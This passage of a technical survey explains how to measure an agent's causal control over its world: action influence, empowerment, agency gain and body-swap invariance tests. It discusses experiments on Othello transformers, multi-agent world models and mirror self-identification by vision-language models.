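Seitzer and colleagues estimated the measure by sampling 64 actions and comparing the next states that a neural network predicted for them. The table shows how well this measure and three other signals detected the states in which the agent could affect an object. A perfect detector has an average precision of 1.

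| Signal | Sliding task | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Action influence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Physical contact, from the simulator | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Uncertainty about the object's next state | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of a transformer | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The third row is further evidence that unpredictability is a poor proxy for control. The robot-arm scores are less certain because the correct answers came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step.

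The measure describes a situation, not a particular action. An arm that moves away from an object within its reach still counts as having influence, because another action would have touched the object.

One can test a world model by comparing the action's influence on each variable in the model's predictions with its influence in the simulator. If the influence is positive in the model but zero in the simulator, the model wrongly predicts that the action changes that variable. Equal values are weaker evidence that the model is correct, because a model that reversed red's moves would also score 1.04 bits.

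The method covers a single step and requires the full state, already divided into entities. Its estimates also depend on the accuracy of the network's predictions, and Seitzer and colleagues found that deep networks sometimes have difficulty learning how actions affect objects.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* extends the calculation to longer horizons and looks for the most influence an agent could have. For n steps it is

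Eₙ(s) = max I(Z ; Sₙ | s)

where Z is the agent's choice among action sequences or policies, Sₙ is the state n steps later, and the maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent chooses. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, illustrate the idea with lights. A dimmer dial gives more empowerment than an on-off switch because it reliably produces more levels of brightness. A dial that sets the brightness at random gives less than the switch, however many levels it has.

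If there are no gusts and we count only red's square, red can reach three squares in one step from the middle of the corridor, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In two steps it can reach five squares, which gives 2.32 bits. Against the wall, its one-step empowerment drops to 1 bit.

Empowerment over the full state is a single number, so it doesn't show which variables respond to the action. Recent work looks for that information in the networks that agents train while maximising empowerment. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026), an agent learns many policies, called skills, while a second network predicts which skill the agent used from the starting and later states. The paper divides the state into three parts: features the agent can change, features it can't change but that affect those it can, and the remaining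 features. In the corridor, red's square belongs to the first part, a wind that came and went by itself would belong to the second, and the colour of a lamp that flickers at random would belong to the third.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that an agent can maximise empowerment while ignoring the third part. Under further assumptions, such as a preference for the simplest policies, the guessing network's representations don't depend on it either. In three simulated environments (a maze, a walking robot and a kitchen), they added noise that affected nothing else. The representations were at least about 1,000 times as sensitive to the features that mattered for control as to the noise.

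However, a representation that ignores the lamp does not separate red from the wind. The agent cannot control the wind, but the wind changes what the agent can achieve, so a good representation may need to keep it. Finding a feature in such a representation is therefore weak evidence that the agent controls that feature. Bastankhah and colleagues leave open whether the representations contain enough to recover the full causal structure. Their theory also assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

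### Separating self-caused from external changes

An agent's observations change partly because of its own actions and partly for other reasons, and both kinds of change appear in the same observations. The biologist Erich von Holst called the self-caused part *reafference* and the externally caused part *exafference*. For example, shaking a branch can feel much like resting a hand on one that the wind is moving.

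In a common biological theory, the brain sends a copy of each motor command to a forward model, which predicts the sensations the movement will cause. The brain treats any sensation the model fails to predict as external. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, ask how a forward model could learn only the self-caused effects if the agent has only ever experienced them mixed with external ones. A model trained on the mixture also learns external effects that are easy to predict. The paper gives the example of a two-legged robot whose forward model, trained on flat ground, had also learned the effect of gravity, so its predictions would be wrong on Mars.

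Their solution is to choose an action that counts as doing nothing, written ∅, and use it as a baseline. The self-caused effect of action a after observation x is

δ(a | x) = E[X′ | x, do(a)] − E[X′ | x, do(∅)]

where X′ is the next observation. This is an action contrast in which the second action is always ∅. A single network f(x, a) learns to predict the total change. Its prediction f(x, ∅) is the external part, and f(x, a) − f(x, ∅) is the self-caused part. Nobody has to label the two parts in the training data.

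Suppose the last action in the corridor was −1, the agent now chooses +1, and the network has a record of both. With 0 as the null action, the expected changes are:

| | Total | External | Self-caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +1.25 | +0.25 | +1 |
| Blue | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The method correctly separates red's step from the average gust, but it counts blue's move as external even though the agent's previous action caused it. Wilkins and Stathis also count leftover motion as external, such as speed from earlier pushes in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. They suggest covering delayed effects by following the action with several null actions, but leave this for future work.

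In the pole task, the network separated the effect of the agent's push from that of gravity. In the Atari game Freeway, it separated the movement of the player's chicken from that of the passing cars. The hardest test put the agent on a rotating platform. When the agent and the platform turned in opposite directions, the two rotations cancelled out in the image, but the network still estimated both. The platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next, which made its rotation easier to predict. The main paper presents these results as graphs and example images without error rates, so they show that the method can work but not how accurate it is.

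The method also assumes that the agent acts only on what it observes. It would fail on the recordings where the operator feels gusts coming and red never moves. The network would learn f(x, −1) = f(x, 0) = 0, although −1 moves red one square to the left. Yiu and colleagues point out more generally that a real agent's actions, unlike ideal interventions, may be caused by the variables they change.

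Some agents have no obvious null action. A drone falls if it switches off its motors, and it isn't clear whether its designer should use switching them off or hovering as the baseline. The choice changes which effects count as caused by the drone, but not the difference between the effects of any two given actions.

Infants seem to gather similar comparisons on their own. In experiments that Yiu and colleagues review, researchers used a ribbon to tie each infant's foot to a mobile, so that kicking moved the mobile. The infants alternated between kicking and lying still rather than kicking as much as possible, so they saw what the mobile did in both cases.

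### Agency gain

Another way to measure what an action contributes is to train one predictor that receives the action and one that doesn't. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, calls the difference between their squared errors *agency gain*:

A = error without the action − error with the action

Ye, an independent researcher, studied one very small recurrent network with 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters. Its world is a signal with a few channels of waves and noise, and the action is a number that shifts one channel. The results illustrate how such measures behave but are little evidence about large world models.

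Agency gain depends on the policy as well as on what the action does. For two predictors of red's next square that both have access to the previous action, agency gain is 0.67 if the agent chooses its three actions at random. It drops to 0.19 under the policy that repeats its action 90% of the time, because the action-blind predictor can usually infer the current action from the previous one. If the agent always chooses +1, the gain is 0. In all three cases, changing the action from −1 to +1 shifts red's next position by 2 squares.

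Ye found the same in practice. When training rewarded the policy directly for agency gain, the policy settled on a nearly constant action and the gain disappeared. Another method tried four candidate actions at each step and chose the one on which the two predictors disagreed most. With this method, knowing the action reduced the error by 84.1% on average over five runs.

A positive gain can also come from correlation. Under the repetitive policy, a predictor that has not retained the last action can predict blue better if it is given the current action.

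To check whether the action-aware predictor uses the action, Ye replaces its action input with 0 while the real action continues to affect the signal. If it does, the ratio of the new error to the normal error should be well above 1.

| Policy | Error reduction from knowing the action | Error ratio with the input cut |
|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| Chosen from four candidates | 84.1% | 16.6 |
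| Nearly constant action | 0.4% | 141.5 |

The first and last rows show how the test can mislead. In the first, the untrained policy produced actions close to 0 during the test, so replacing them with 0 changed almost nothing. In the last, the predictions had come to depend on the constant action, so removing it caused a huge error. Ye therefore disregards the ratio in that row. Even a valid ratio shows only that the predictor depends on its action input. A corridor model that wrongly ties blue to the current action would also predict worse without that input, so the test can't replace a comparison with the simulator.

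### Using an action without a record of it

Ye also asked whether the network keeps a record that it is acting. In the main experiment, the action switched on and off, and an extra training signal pushed the network to encode which phase it was in. In a control network, random noise replaced the network's own actions. The noise matched those actions in mean, variance and correlation from one step to the next, but did not depend on the network's state.

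After this training, a readout detected whether the action was on with 95.3% accuracy in the main network and 91.9% in the control. Ye then removed the extra signal, froze all the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was 94.9% in the main network but fell to 53.9% in the control, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

Ye concludes that a network keeps a record of its actions only while the record helps it predict. The difference is large, but Ye's explanation for it is uncertain. The control's weights were frozen, so it can't have unlearned the record, and its activations must have moved away from those the readout was trained on. The control also breaks the link from the network's state to its action, while Ye's explanation depends on the link from the action to the signal. If the noise still shifted the signal, a record of when the noise was on would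 have helped the control predict too.

A related experiment tested whether the network kept a record of its recent actions. In the 50 steps after an action stopped, a probe detected the action only 12.3% of the time, even though training had encouraged the network to encode this information. When Ye added a running average of the size of the network's recent actions as an input, detection rose to 56.5%. In a separate measurement, knowing the action reduced prediction error by about 81% with or without that input.

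A model can therefore use its action without encoding, in a form a probe can read, that it has been acting. Ye calls this the *encoding gap*. The gap is not very surprising when effects are immediate, because the predictor receives the current action directly and an action that has stopped no longer matters for the next prediction. The added input also nearly gives the network the answer. In the corridor, by contrast, blue's delay means the model needs a record of the last action, so a missing record would be a fault.

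### Mimics, shared control and identical bodies

In a version of the corridor without gusts, an added green body always makes the same move as red. If green's program reads the agent's command or copies red, changing the agent's action also changes green's move, so the agent controls both bodies. If green follows its own policy and happens to choose the same actions, changing the agent's action doesn't affect green's move. The recordings can be identical in both cases. When green responds to the change, the tester can then set red's state directly, moving red without changing the command. If green moves too, it is copying red rather than reading the command.

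Shared control can completely hide the effect of an action. Suppose two people each have a button, and the red object moves right if either presses. When both press, changing one person's action makes no difference, so neither alone has control in that situation, although together they determine the outcome. A tester has to change both actions to discover their joint effect.

The problem is worse if red moves right when the two people make the same choice and left when they don't. If the second person decides by tossing a coin, red moves right half the time whatever the first person does, so the two interventional distributions are the same and mutual information is 0. But in cloned branches with the same coin toss, changing the first person's action reverses red's movement every time. The tester can detect this control by including the coin toss in the state.

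The tester needs a longer horizon to detect delayed effects, and should compare the branches at every step up to it. If an action opens a door that closes again two steps later, a comparison at the third step alone would miss the change. But a very long horizon isn't informative, because small differences between the branches can grow until almost everything differs.

Passive methods, which look for agents in recordings alone, have trouble with identical bodies. One approach groups variables that carry information about one another, then checks that each group is nearly independent of the rest, given its inputs and outputs. It would treat two window blinds with separate motors and light sensors as a single agent if they always rose and fell together. No analysis of their movements can distinguish them, because each blind's position exactly predicts the other's. Covering one sensor would distinguish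 them, because the blinds would then move differently.

### Finding agents by intervening

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. This definition concerns whether the choice of action responds to its consequences, which is a different question from causal control, where the outcome must respond to the action.

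Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Going right gets it the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the rule so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. The experimenter can then infer that the mouse's choice depends on where the cheese tends to be.

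This takes a different intervention from moving the cheese once. Kenton and colleagues distinguish between changing a variable in a single episode, after the policy is fixed, and changing the rule that determines that variable over many episodes, so that the system can adapt. To find causal links, the experimenter changes one variable, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one responds.

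A thermostat doesn't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, so it is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

The tester could apply the same idea to the green mimic by reversing its motor, so that the command to go right moves it left, and letting it practise for many episodes. If green only copies commands, it will keep sending the same ones, but if it has a goal of its own, it will change them.

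Under shared control, where a human can override the agent, the agent's choice and the action carried out are separate variables, and a tester can set either. Setting the action carried out shows what the motor does. To find out how much control the agent has left, the tester sets the choice instead. If the human overrides 40% of choices, regardless of what they are, changing the choice from −1 to +1 moves red by an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 squares.

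Kenton and colleagues guarantee a correct answer only under strong assumptions. The experimenter must already have the right variables, so the method doesn't find bodies in raw pixels. The experimenter must also be able to change the rule behind each variable freely, and every agent must learn of the changes and respond optimally. Even then, these experiments can't distinguish one agent that makes two unrelated decisions for unrelated goals from two separate agents, so Kenton and colleagues assume that such decisions belong to separate agents.

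## Self/other invariance and body-swap tests

Two bodies can have different controllers and still obey the same physics. If an agent drives one of two identical carts on a track, the same push still moves either cart the same distance. A world model that has learned this can use all its recordings of one cart to predict the other. A model that has learned separate rules for "the agent's cart" and "the other cart" may fail when the carts swap roles.

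*Self/other invariance* means that a model applies the same mechanics to the agent's body and to another body of the same kind. A *body-swap test* exchanges something between two bodies. The term is descriptive rather than an established name.

### The exact condition

Write the state of two bodies as s = (x₁, x₂) and the commands that reach them as a = (u₁, u₂). A swap exchanges the two entries, so swap (x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁). A predictor f is self/other invariant if, for every state and every pair of commands,

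f(swap s, swap a) = swap f(s, a)

The equation means that swapping the bodies and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then swapping. Mathematicians call this property equivariance, because the prediction changes along with the input while the rule stays the same. If outcomes are random, the equation applies to their distributions.

The corridor satisfies the condition if there are no gusts. Suppose red is on square 4 and receives +1, while blue is on square 7 and receives −1. They move to squares 5 and 6. If the tester swaps both their squares and their commands, red starts on square 7 with −1 and blue on square 4 with +1, and they move to squares 6 and 5. If the tester swaps only the squares, red moves from 7 to 8 and blue from 4 to 3. A correct model has to predict that this outcome differs from the original one with the bodies exchanged.

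Both bodies in this corridor have the same mechanics, since each moves by the command it receives. Their controllers differ, because red receives the agent's action immediately and blue receives it one step later. A full prediction therefore has two stages, working out which command reaches each body and then how that body moves. Self/other invariance concerns only the second stage. Many world models take only the agent's action as input and have to infer the other body's command, so an error after a swap can come from either stage. A model that accepts a separate command for each body can be tested on the mechanics alone.

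With gusts, the corridor itself breaks the condition. On square 4 with the command +1, red lands on 5 or 6, but blue always lands on 5, so a correct model of the windy corridor must break the condition too. The tester can restore the condition by treating exposure to wind as part of a body's state and swapping that as well. An informative swap must leave at least one property where it was, because swapping every property, including colour, changes only the numbering of the bodies and leaves the picture the same.

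### Four swaps

- **Places.** The bodies exchange squares. Each keeps its colour and its controller.
- **Appearance.** The bodies exchange colours. Each keeps its square and its controller.
- **Control.** The bodies exchange controllers, so blue responds to the current action and red responds one step late. Squares and colours stay the same.
- **Internal representation.** The environment stays the same, and the tester exchanges the parts of the model's activations that represent the two bodies. If the model uses those parts, its predictions for the bodies should change places.

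Suppose three models have trained on recordings of the windless corridor and all three predict those recordings perfectly. In every episode, red starts on square 4, blue starts on square 7, and red responds to the current action. The first model tracks control by inferring from recent movements which body responds at once. The second tracks colour and always applies the current action to red. The third tracks starting place and applies the action to whichever body started further left.

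Each test episode begins after the swap, with the last action set to 0. The agent chooses +1 and then −1, which reveals the body that responds immediately. It then chooses +1 again, and the models predict the result. The table lists red's square first and blue's second.

| Swap | True outcome | Tracks control | Tracks colour | Tracks starting place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 7 |
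| Places | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Appearance | 7, 5 | 7, 5 | 9, 3 | 7, 5 |
| Control | 4, 8 | 4, 8 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

The model that tracks colour passes the places swap, and the model that tracks starting place passes the appearance swap. Both fail the control swap with the same wrong prediction, so that swap doesn't distinguish them. A tester therefore needs at least two of the swaps to find out which cue a model relies on. Each model relies on a cue that never fails in normal play, as did the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle.

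A body in this corridor has only a place, a colour and a controller, so swapping any two of these properties between two bodies produces the same episode as swapping the third. A tester who can't repaint the bodies can swap their places and controllers instead.

### Why a control swap needs evidence first

At the start of an episode, the corridor looks the same whether or not the tester has swapped the controllers. If red responded to the current action in every recording, the best prediction is that it will do so again. A wrong prediction on the first step is therefore not a fault in the model, so scoring should begin only after the model has received evidence of the swap.

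A step provides evidence only if the current action differs from the last one. Otherwise both bodies receive the same command and move identically. An agent that always chooses +1 soon produces no evidence, and one that repeats its previous action 90% of the time produces evidence once every ten steps on average. A tester should choose the first few actions deliberately, as in the table, and keep both bodies away from the walls.

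The natural score is the number of steps the model takes to switch, compared with an ideal observer that knows the rules and considers both assignments possible. In the windless corridor, this observer needs one informative step. A model may never switch if its training gave the alternative a probability of zero, because by Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. In that case, the tester can train a second copy on episodes in which the controlled body varies. If the second copy learns to switch, the first failed because of its data, not its architecture.

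Identifying which body a player controls takes more evidence when there are more bodies, but not much more. If a player controls one of four identical figures and the other three move at random in four directions, each of the three will match the player's first k moves with probability 1/4ᵏ. The probability that none of them matches is (1 − 1/4ᵏ)³, which is 42% after one move, 82% after two and 95% after three.

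### Self-finding games

*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) tested people and learning algorithms on several tasks based on simple video games, in which players had to identify themselves among a set of candidates to play effectively. The 124 human players were nearly optimal, but well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, even though they excel at much more complex video games.

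The study treats the self as a representation of one's body at a specific time and place, together with the recognition that this body is the agent. On that view, finding oneself is a computation that a player may have to repeat in each new setting. An algorithm can skip this computation in most video games because the player's figure looks the same in every episode, so it can learn a fixed link between that appearance and good actions. That may explain how an algorithm could master a complex game and still fail in this study.

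Like the experiments with edited Atari games, these tasks test agents, so they give only indirect evidence about world models. A more direct test could use the same games, giving a world model a short history and a new action and checking whether it predicts which figure the action will move.

The standard mathematical model of an agent acting under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process, doesn't ordinarily represent the agent's own perspective explicitly. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* adds a level at which the agent first chooses a representation of itself and its world, then plans from that perspective. On two sets of "centering games", this model explained features of this kind of problem solving that alternative models did not, especially the difficulty of searching through possible representations of a problem.

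### Reasoning models in unfamiliar games

Later language models can sometimes work out by experiment which object they control. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models with human players on unfamiliar grid games. The models received each object's colour and position as text, with nothing to show which object they controlled.

In one game, DeepSeek V3.2 received a prompt that listed only the possible actions and the answer format. Its first reasoning trace ran to 12,115 characters, most of them about which object, if any, was the player. The model then chose "up", and a dark blue object moved from (6, 9) to (6, 8). In its next trace, the model identified dark blue as the player, and it went on to win the level.

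That conclusion was correct but based on only one move. An object moving at random in four directions would also have gone up one time in four, so a second move in a different direction would have been an easy check.

Across the games, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of levels with a prompt that also gave general hints, compared with 75% for people and 28% for a deep Q-network. When Botos and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning and left only observations and actions in its context, its score fell to 18%. These scores cover everything the games require, such as discovering rules and planning routes, so they don't measure how often or how quickly a model finds itself.

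### Finding one's own reflection

Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested self-identification more directly. They placed vision-language models in a simulated room with a first-person view. Each agent had to go to the cube that matched its own body colour, which it could see only in an unlabelled mirror.

Other versions of the task removed the mirror, included a false statement about the agent's colour, or added one to six other agents that could look similar or identical. In the last version, the agent was supposed to find the reflection that followed its own actions. For six of the eight models, the table shows the share of episodes in which the model chose the correct cube.

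| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Gemma4 26B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The second column is needed to interpret the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in about half the episodes when it had no way to see its own colour, so its score of 0.91 with the mirror overstates how often it used the mirror. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored lower with the mirror, but its score dropped more without it, which is better evidence that it relied on its reflection.

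The lookalike scores are weaker evidence of self-identification than they seem, because a model that mistakes another agent's reflection for its own still goes to the right cube if the two agents have the same colour. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Ministral 3 14B did better among lookalikes than alone. The difference could also be chance, since the standard errors are about 0.1, consistent with only 21 episodes per score. Giving every other agent a different colour from the tested one would stop models from reaching the right cube through this mistake. Swapping control of two agents halfway through an episode would be a stricter test, because the correct answer would change while the picture stayed the same.

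Most models had little trouble looking in the mirror. Gemma4 26B saw it in 95% of the lookalike episodes but still scored 0.19. Ziliotto and colleagues note that success in such tests may come from matching movements to what one sees, and they don't interpret it as self-awareness. This matching is the ability a body-swap test is meant to measure.

The false statement separates what a model has read about itself from what it can see, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to have relied on the text. A similar swap can test whether a language model keeps its own information apart from what it attributes to others. Suppose Ann puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves the key to a box. Ann should look in the drawer and Ben in the box. If the tester swaps the names throughout the story, the answers about Ann and Ben should also swap, but the answer about where the key really is should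 stay the same. A model that always gives the key's true location would fail the question about whoever left the room, in both versions.

### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

A network can also learn an invariant representation. OthelloGPT receives only a list of moves, without labels for who made them. Li and colleagues had needed a nonlinear probe to read the board as black, white and empty tiles. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer version and fitted linear probes with two sets of labels. They credit an earlier blog post by Neel Nanda with suggesting that a linear probe might be enough.

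| Labels | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 75.7% | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 90.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

"Mine" means that a disc belongs to the player about to move. The first row is close to the score of a probe that separates empty tiles from occupied ones but guesses the colours. On average over a game, about 53% of tiles are occupied, so getting all the empty tiles and half the occupied ones right gives roughly 73%.

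The labels make such a difference because converting between them requires multiplication. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, whereas a nonlinear probe can do both, which is how Li and colleagues were able to read the colours.

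Othello's rules are the same for both players. If the colours of all the discs are swapped along with whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. The board also stays the same when described in terms of "mine" and "yours", so a network that represents it this way has to learn the rules only once. Its architecture didn't force this representation, because it could have learned separate rules for black and white.

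Hazineh and colleagues edited the representation to test whether the network uses it. They took a position with two possible next moves and ran the network on the second. They then changed the activations at a single layer until the probe decoded the board that the first move would have produced. If the network uses that board, its predictions should resemble those after the first move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had almost no effect in the last two layers, even though the probe was most accurate there. In a one-layer network, the probe also decoded the board well, but the edits failed.

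These edits changed the board from one legal continuation to another. A true internal swap would exchange "mine" and "yours" on every tile. The network should then predict the other player's legal moves, and a program that implements the rules can check those predictions exactly.

The evidence concerns whose turn it is rather than a self, because OthelloGPT controls neither player and "mine" changes owner after almost every move. The network might simply be tracking whether the number of moves so far is odd or even, which normally determines who moves next. In layers 3 and 4, nearly all the attention heads attend to only one player's moves, which are usually every other entry in the move list. Games in which a player has to pass could distinguish the two explanations, because the opponent then moves twice in a row.

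### World models with several agents

A world model for several agents has to share what they have in common while keeping them distinct. Solaris, a video model of two-player Minecraft, learns a separate identity vector for each player. In *Gamma-World*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) object that players with identical abilities shouldn't be treated differently because of their position in a list, and that learned vectors tie the model to a fixed set of players.

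The γ-World model assigns each player a corner of a regular simplex, whose corners are all equally far apart. For four players, the simplex is a tetrahedron, and the squared distance between any two corners is 8/3. Numbering the players from 1 to 4 along a line would instead put players 1 and 4 three times as far apart as players 1 and 2. All players also share one action encoder, so "forward" has the same representation whoever presses the key.

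The network can treat the corners differently even though they are equally far apart, because they lie in different directions from one another and its learned weights can respond to direction as well as distance. Liu and colleagues therefore assign the corners at random during training and also shuffle the order of the players, which discourages the network from treating any corner as special. So the invariance comes partly from the architecture and partly from training. A tester could measure how complete it is by swapping the two players' corners while keeping the opening frames, actions and noise the same. Any change in the videos would be a departure from invariance.

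Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train one world model, MATWM, on equal amounts of experience from every agent. They distinguish the agents by giving each its own action numbers. If the first agent's actions are 0, 1 and 2, the second agent's are 3, 4 and 5. The model must therefore learn from the data that 0 and 3 are the same command. A swap test must renumber the actions when it exchanges the agents, or it will give the model the wrong identity and the wrong command.

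Deihim and colleagues also add a separate module that predicts what teammates will do, which keeps other agents' controllers partly separate from the mechanics. *Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes a stricter division, in which the random part of a Dreamer-type model's hidden state is split into one component for the environment and one for the teammate's behaviour. The paper reports no experiments, but the proposal could be tested by replacing the teammate with another whose body is identical. This should change the teammate component and leave the environment component unchanged.

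*SWAM* (Kang, Li et al., 2026) models movement separately from images in a four-player first-person shooter. A small model predicts every player's position from the keys pressed, using shared rules for walking, jumping and gravity plus a learned correction for walls and landings. Over ten minutes, its average position error is about 0.7 metres in an arena 20 metres across. A second, much larger model draws the view and, unlike the first, uses a learned identity vector for each player.

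In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave the four characters different looks and retrained the video model. The characters it drew had the right look 95.55% of the time. This shows that the model links identities to looks reliably, but the experiment didn't test an appearance swap, because each character kept the same look throughout.

### Built-in invariance and transfer to more players

Suppose a corridor model applies one function g to each body in turn:

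f(s, a) = (g(x₁, u₁), g(x₂, u₂))

This model satisfies the swap condition whatever g is, even before training. If g moves each body in the opposite direction to its command, the model is still perfectly invariant but puts each moving body two squares from where it should be. Passing a swap test is therefore no evidence that such a model has learned anything. The tester has to compare its predictions with the simulator, and should also run the test on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy passes too, the invariance comes from the architecture.

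Built-in invariance can also cause prediction errors. In the windy corridor, gusts move red by an average of a quarter of a square per step and never move blue. If g receives no information about colour and trains equally on both bodies, its best average prediction is a drift of an eighth of a square per step for each, which is wrong for both.

A stronger test of learned invariance leaves gaps in the training data. For example, the recordings could show the red body at the right-hand wall many times but never the blue one. If the model predicts that blue will stop there, and its architecture didn't force that prediction, it has transferred what it learned about one body to the other. MATWM's numbering of actions would suit this test because the network has to learn that two agents' commands correspond.

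Transfer to a different number of players is weaker evidence than a swap. Liu and colleagues trained γ-World on two players and ran it with four without further training. In their examples, the four views stay synchronised. But training had already used all four corners of the tetrahedron, two at a time, so the extra players did not need new identities. Visual consistency is also a looser standard than agreement with a known outcome. A model that made the first player's steps slightly too long could still produce four convincing videos, but swapping the first two players would reveal the error.

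Kang and colleagues' results show that transfer doesn't require symmetric identities. They ran their four-player video model on a two-player version of the game by blanking out two of its players. The model drew the other player in the right place 68.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% in the four-player game. It uses learned identity vectors, which Liu and colleagues criticise in Solaris. Going from four players to two is easier than going up, because the model has already used every identity it needs. To extend Solaris from two players to four, Kang and colleagues had to add identity vectors and train all 1.8 billion parameters again.

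### Controls for a swap test

A model may fail a swap test because the two bodies respond differently to the same conditions, as red and blue do in the wind, rather than because it lacks self/other invariance. To check, the tester puts each body in turn on the same square with the same command and compares their movements in the reference simulator. If the movements differ, the model should reproduce the difference, so the tester should judge it against the simulator's outcome after the swap rather than against the swap condition.

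In first-person worlds, the viewpoint usually moves with control, so nearly every pixel changes when a player takes over another body. A fixed overhead camera avoids this problem. If the model works only with first-person views, the tester can make the two changes separately, first moving the camera to the other body while the agent keeps controlling the original one, then swapping control while the camera stays where it is. A model that fails as soon as the camera moves has a problem with the viewpoint, regardless of what it has learned about control.

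The other agent may also react to the swap. If blue had a policy of chasing red, exchanging their places would make blue turn round, and a model could mispredict blue's movement because of blue's policy rather than its mechanics. To test the mechanics, the tester records both bodies' commands beforehand and replays them after the swap. The tester can then let the other agent choose freely in a second run, to test whether the model predicts its controller. The second run is informative only if the recordings contain different controllers. The four bots that produced the training data for *SWAM* all follow the same policy, so exchanging their controllers would change nothing.

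Finally, a model might fail because the swapped picture is unfamiliar, not because it has confused the bodies. This could happen if blue has never been to the left of red in the recordings. In the windless corridor, the agent can reach the same arrangement without an edit. If it keeps choosing −1, both bodies end up on square 1. When it then chooses +1, red moves to square 2 while blue, still carrying out the last −1, stays against the wall. Red is now on the right, and the model has received every frame that led there, so its predictions from this state can serve as the control for the edited one. For appearance swaps, the tester can paint both bodies in new colours without exchanging anything else. A model that fails on that picture too is reacting to the unfamiliar colours.
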